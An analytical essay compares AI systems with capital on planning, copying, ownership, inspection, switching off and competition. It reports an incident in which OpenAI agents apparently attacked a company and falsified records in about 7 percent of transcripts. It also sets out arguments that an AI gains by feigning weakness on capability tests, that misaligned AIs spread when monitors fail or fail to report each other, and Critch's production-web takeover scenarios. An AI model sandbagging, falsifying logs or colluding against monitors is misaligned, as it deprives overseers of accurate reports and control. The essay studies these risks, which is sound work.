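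No one has found planning of this kind in capital as a whole. But the 700 agents didn't necessarily form a single mind. The busiest coordinator gave out only about a tenth of the assignments during its active periods, and agents kept duplicating one another's work. One agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious, according to a passage quoted in a LessWrong discussion of the *Brief independent investigation*. METR's evidence is also limited, because its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to analyze the records, and they describe those agents as often unreliable.

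These agents plausibly held power themselves for a few days under Lazar's test of who holds power, which the market failed because it makes no choices. They affected a company and the people who depend on it, and one agent's refusal suggests that the others could have refused too. OpenAI owned the computers and could have ended the runs at any moment, but it identified its own agents as the likely attackers only on July 20, a week after the attack, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

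In ordinary work, developers report that their systems still need people. OpenAI announced an "automated research intern" in September 2026, but people had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks it completed successfully, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. In a post that month on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision. Anthropic's own models made these ratings. An agent can plan over several days, but neither company claims that its agents can run a laboratory by themselves.

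### Speed and copies

A mill owner who wanted another skilled weaver had to find or train one. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a company can copy a trained AI system for the cost of the computers it runs on, and the copies work day and night. Automated systems can also do damage faster than people can react. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, recall the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs from many companies together wiped more than a trillion dollars off American share prices within minutes. People reversed the damage afterwards, but they could not have acted in time to prevent it.

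Copying also removes variety. Among a hundred mill owners, a few usually disagreed with the rest, and some of them supported shorter hours, but a hundred copies of an AI system are likely to share the same flaw. But a developer that finds the flaw can correct every copy it runs with a single update, while factory inspectors had to visit the mills one at a time. The developer loses that advantage once it releases the model for anyone to download.

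### Ownership and the law

An AI system can't own property, so whatever it earns belongs to a person or a company. Capital has stronger protection because its owners can go to court to defend it. If a government bans an AI system, the company that owns it may contest the ban, but the system itself can't.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes the "A-corp," a new kind of company with human owners that would give AI agents a legal identity and make clear who is liable for what they do. The paper answers the objection that A-corps would speed up humanity's loss of power by arguing that the profits from automating work have to go somewhere and that much of the remedy is political. It also notes that an owner is unlikely to let an A-corp's money serve the AI's private goals.

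But the owner can prevent this only if she notices. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to make too many business decisions, too quickly, for people to check. Someone who inherits a fortune but can't read the accounts depends on the honesty of whoever manages it, even though she legally owns it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that AI that failed to represent its owners could take over their economic influence in this way. Ownership protects people from AI only to the extent that the AI serves its owners, and it is uncertain whether training will produce AI that does.

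Mohseni argues that if people no longer had any leverage, stronger laws to protect them would need an enforcer powerful enough to restrain advanced AI. If that enforcer were another AI system, people's safety would depend on its values.

### Inspection

A Victorian factory inspector could examine a mill's books and question its workers, but nobody can read an AI system's goals in the same way from the billions of numbers inside it. Developers can, however, give a system the same test a thousand times. Many systems also write out their reasoning as they work, and inspectors had no comparable record of a mill owner's thinking. METR received about 1,300 such records from OpenAI.

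Even so, the agents in the July incident looked for ways to falsify their records. METR found false entries, all on a small scale, in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. Mill owners also obstructed inspectors, by using shifting relays of workers.

Mohseni describes a situation in which inspection would fail even with well-meaning systems. Suppose people will stop any AI that tests show to be highly capable. Continuing is worth 100 to such an AI, and the tests catch 40 percent of systems that pretend to be weaker. Pretending then brings it 60 on average, so it gains by pretending if the downside of doing so is less than 60. This holds whether it wants to continue for people's sake or for its own. Mohseni concludes that a decision to stop an AI shouldn't depend on its measured capability alone.

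### Switching off

Nobody can switch off a market. If a government closes one bakery, the others bake more. But people can turn off the computers that an AI system runs on, and developers stopped some of their own systems in 2026. Activity among the agents in the July incident fell sharply after many of their runs ended.

The off switch is less useful when people can't do without what it controls. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that an organization may have the legal right and the physical means to stop a system but no workable alternative to it. A hospital can turn off the program that schedules its nurses and orders its drugs if someone on the staff still knows how to do both. If everyone who knew has left, turning it off will harm patients. The hospital could prevent this by keeping people trained and practicing the changeover, but a competitor that saved the expense would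 look more efficient until something went wrong. Critch and Russell compare such dependence to that of ants that live on acacia trees and lose the ability to digest anything else.

Mohseni adds a reason why people might use the switch even when everyone could gain by continuing. Suppose people and an AI each receive 50 now. More advanced AI would raise the total to 300, but people expect to be so weak by then that they would get only 30, so they do better to stop. If the AI could bind itself now to give them 60 later, both sides would gain by continuing. But a party that expects to become stronger can't easily make such a promise credible, so people would have to secure it while they can still stop the work.

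### Companies that run themselves

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, thinks the worst outcome would combine capital and AI, which the comparison treats as separate. In his 2021 essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, companies adopt software to advise managers, then find that it can replace the managers. Slower companies fall behind and have to follow. Automated companies in mining, construction, power and precision manufacturing trade increasingly with one another, until this "production web" can run without anything from outside. Goods are cheap and plentiful at first, and directors can't tell whether the companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity." By the time people are sure, they depend on the web too much to stop it, and it uses up the farmland, water and air they need.

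Critch tells the story in three versions, and people die out in all of them. Managers lose their jobs first in one, engineers do in another, and in the third the banks automate themselves rather than fall behind. He concludes that aligning or shutting down one company wouldn't be enough, because competition would put another in its place, and that people also need to reduce the competitive pressure. He doesn't call the process an agent because he thinks the term would confuse more than it would help. His view is the system reading, with AI in place of the mill owners. Critch wrote the same ending for all three versions, so they illustrate the idea but aren't evidence for it.

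In the later version by Critch and Russell, the software learns its objectives by imitating business leaders and ends up pursuing some mixture of profit, size, market share and status that nobody can interpret. The companies would be under the same pressure as the two mills, but they would have no workers who could strike and would not depend on customers spending their wages. Kalecki showed that owners can keep up profits by buying from one another, which suggests that these companies could sustain themselves by trading among themselves.

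How strongly competition would push companies in this direction depends on how much growth they would lose by resisting. Suppose one group of automated companies grows by 30 percent a year, and another grows by 29 percent because it spends a little of its income on people's welfare. If they start equal, the second group still holds about 40 percent of the total after fifty years. Companies could easily afford this much generosity. Keeping people in charge could slow their growth much more, since a company that waits a day for a manager's approval may lose every deal to a rival that answers in a second. Competition may therefore leave people comfortable while removing them from decisions. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, to distinguish it from cases in which AI outbids people for land and energy, leaving them unable to meet their basic needs.

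Competition would also select among AI systems themselves. In another of Mohseni's results, an aligned system leaves people part of what it controls, say 10 percent, while a misaligned one keeps everything and so grows faster. If monitors catch 30 percent of the misaligned systems and take half of their resources, misaligned systems lose 15 percent on average, which is more than aligned systems give up, and they die out. If the monitors catch only 15 percent, the average loss is 7.5 percent and misaligned systems spread. Monitoring is less effective when the monitors are AI systems from the same population, because the misaligned ones don't report each other. Even if such monitors would otherwise catch 30 percent, misaligned systems take over once they make up more than a third of the population. Mohseni also counts it as a sanction when a misaligned system loses resources because customers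 leave it or its developer retires it. Competition could therefore help if customers can recognize a misaligned system.

Workers would probably compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone, according to *Who's in Charge?* (2026). If those teams are more efficient but their work reflects people's values less well, the economy could start to drift away from those values while people still hold most jobs.

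*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises the main difficulty for the production web, explaining why the people in charge would let it happen. A few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the governments that matter most. If their AI systems were honest, these people would learn of the danger in time, and because they deal with one another repeatedly, they could keep to an agreement. The twenty-six pottery firms partly answer this, because they knew how they were harming the children and still couldn't agree among themselves to stop. But they asked for a law, and Parliament passed one. The production web therefore requires either AI that misleads its owners or owners who understand the warning but can neither agree to stop nor find a government able to bind them. It would also have to replace the people who mine copper and maintain power lines, and nobody has yet built a loop of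 companies that can operate without them.

On each of these points, something that people learned from capital carries over to AI and something does not.

| | What carries over to AI | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on people | Workers whom nothing can replace have leverage | A general strike loses most of its force if AI does most of the work |
| Origin of goals | Rewards can produce behavior that nobody intended | Developers choose what training rewards, while nobody chose growth as capital's standard |
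| Planning | Rival companies have no common plan | AI agents can plan together and delegate, while a market can't |
| Speed and copying | Trading software already moves faster than people can react | Copies share one another's flaws, and a developer can correct all the copies it runs |
| Ownership | Owners receive the income and may still lack control | An AI system can't defend property in court, as owners of capital can |
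| Inspection | Those under inspection may have reasons to hide things | Developers can repeat a test exactly and read a system's written reasoning |
| Switching off | Stopping costs more as people come to depend on the system | Somebody can turn off an AI system, but nobody can turn off a market |
| Competition | A company that holds back alone may lose to its rivals | Fully automated companies might need neither workers nor their wages |
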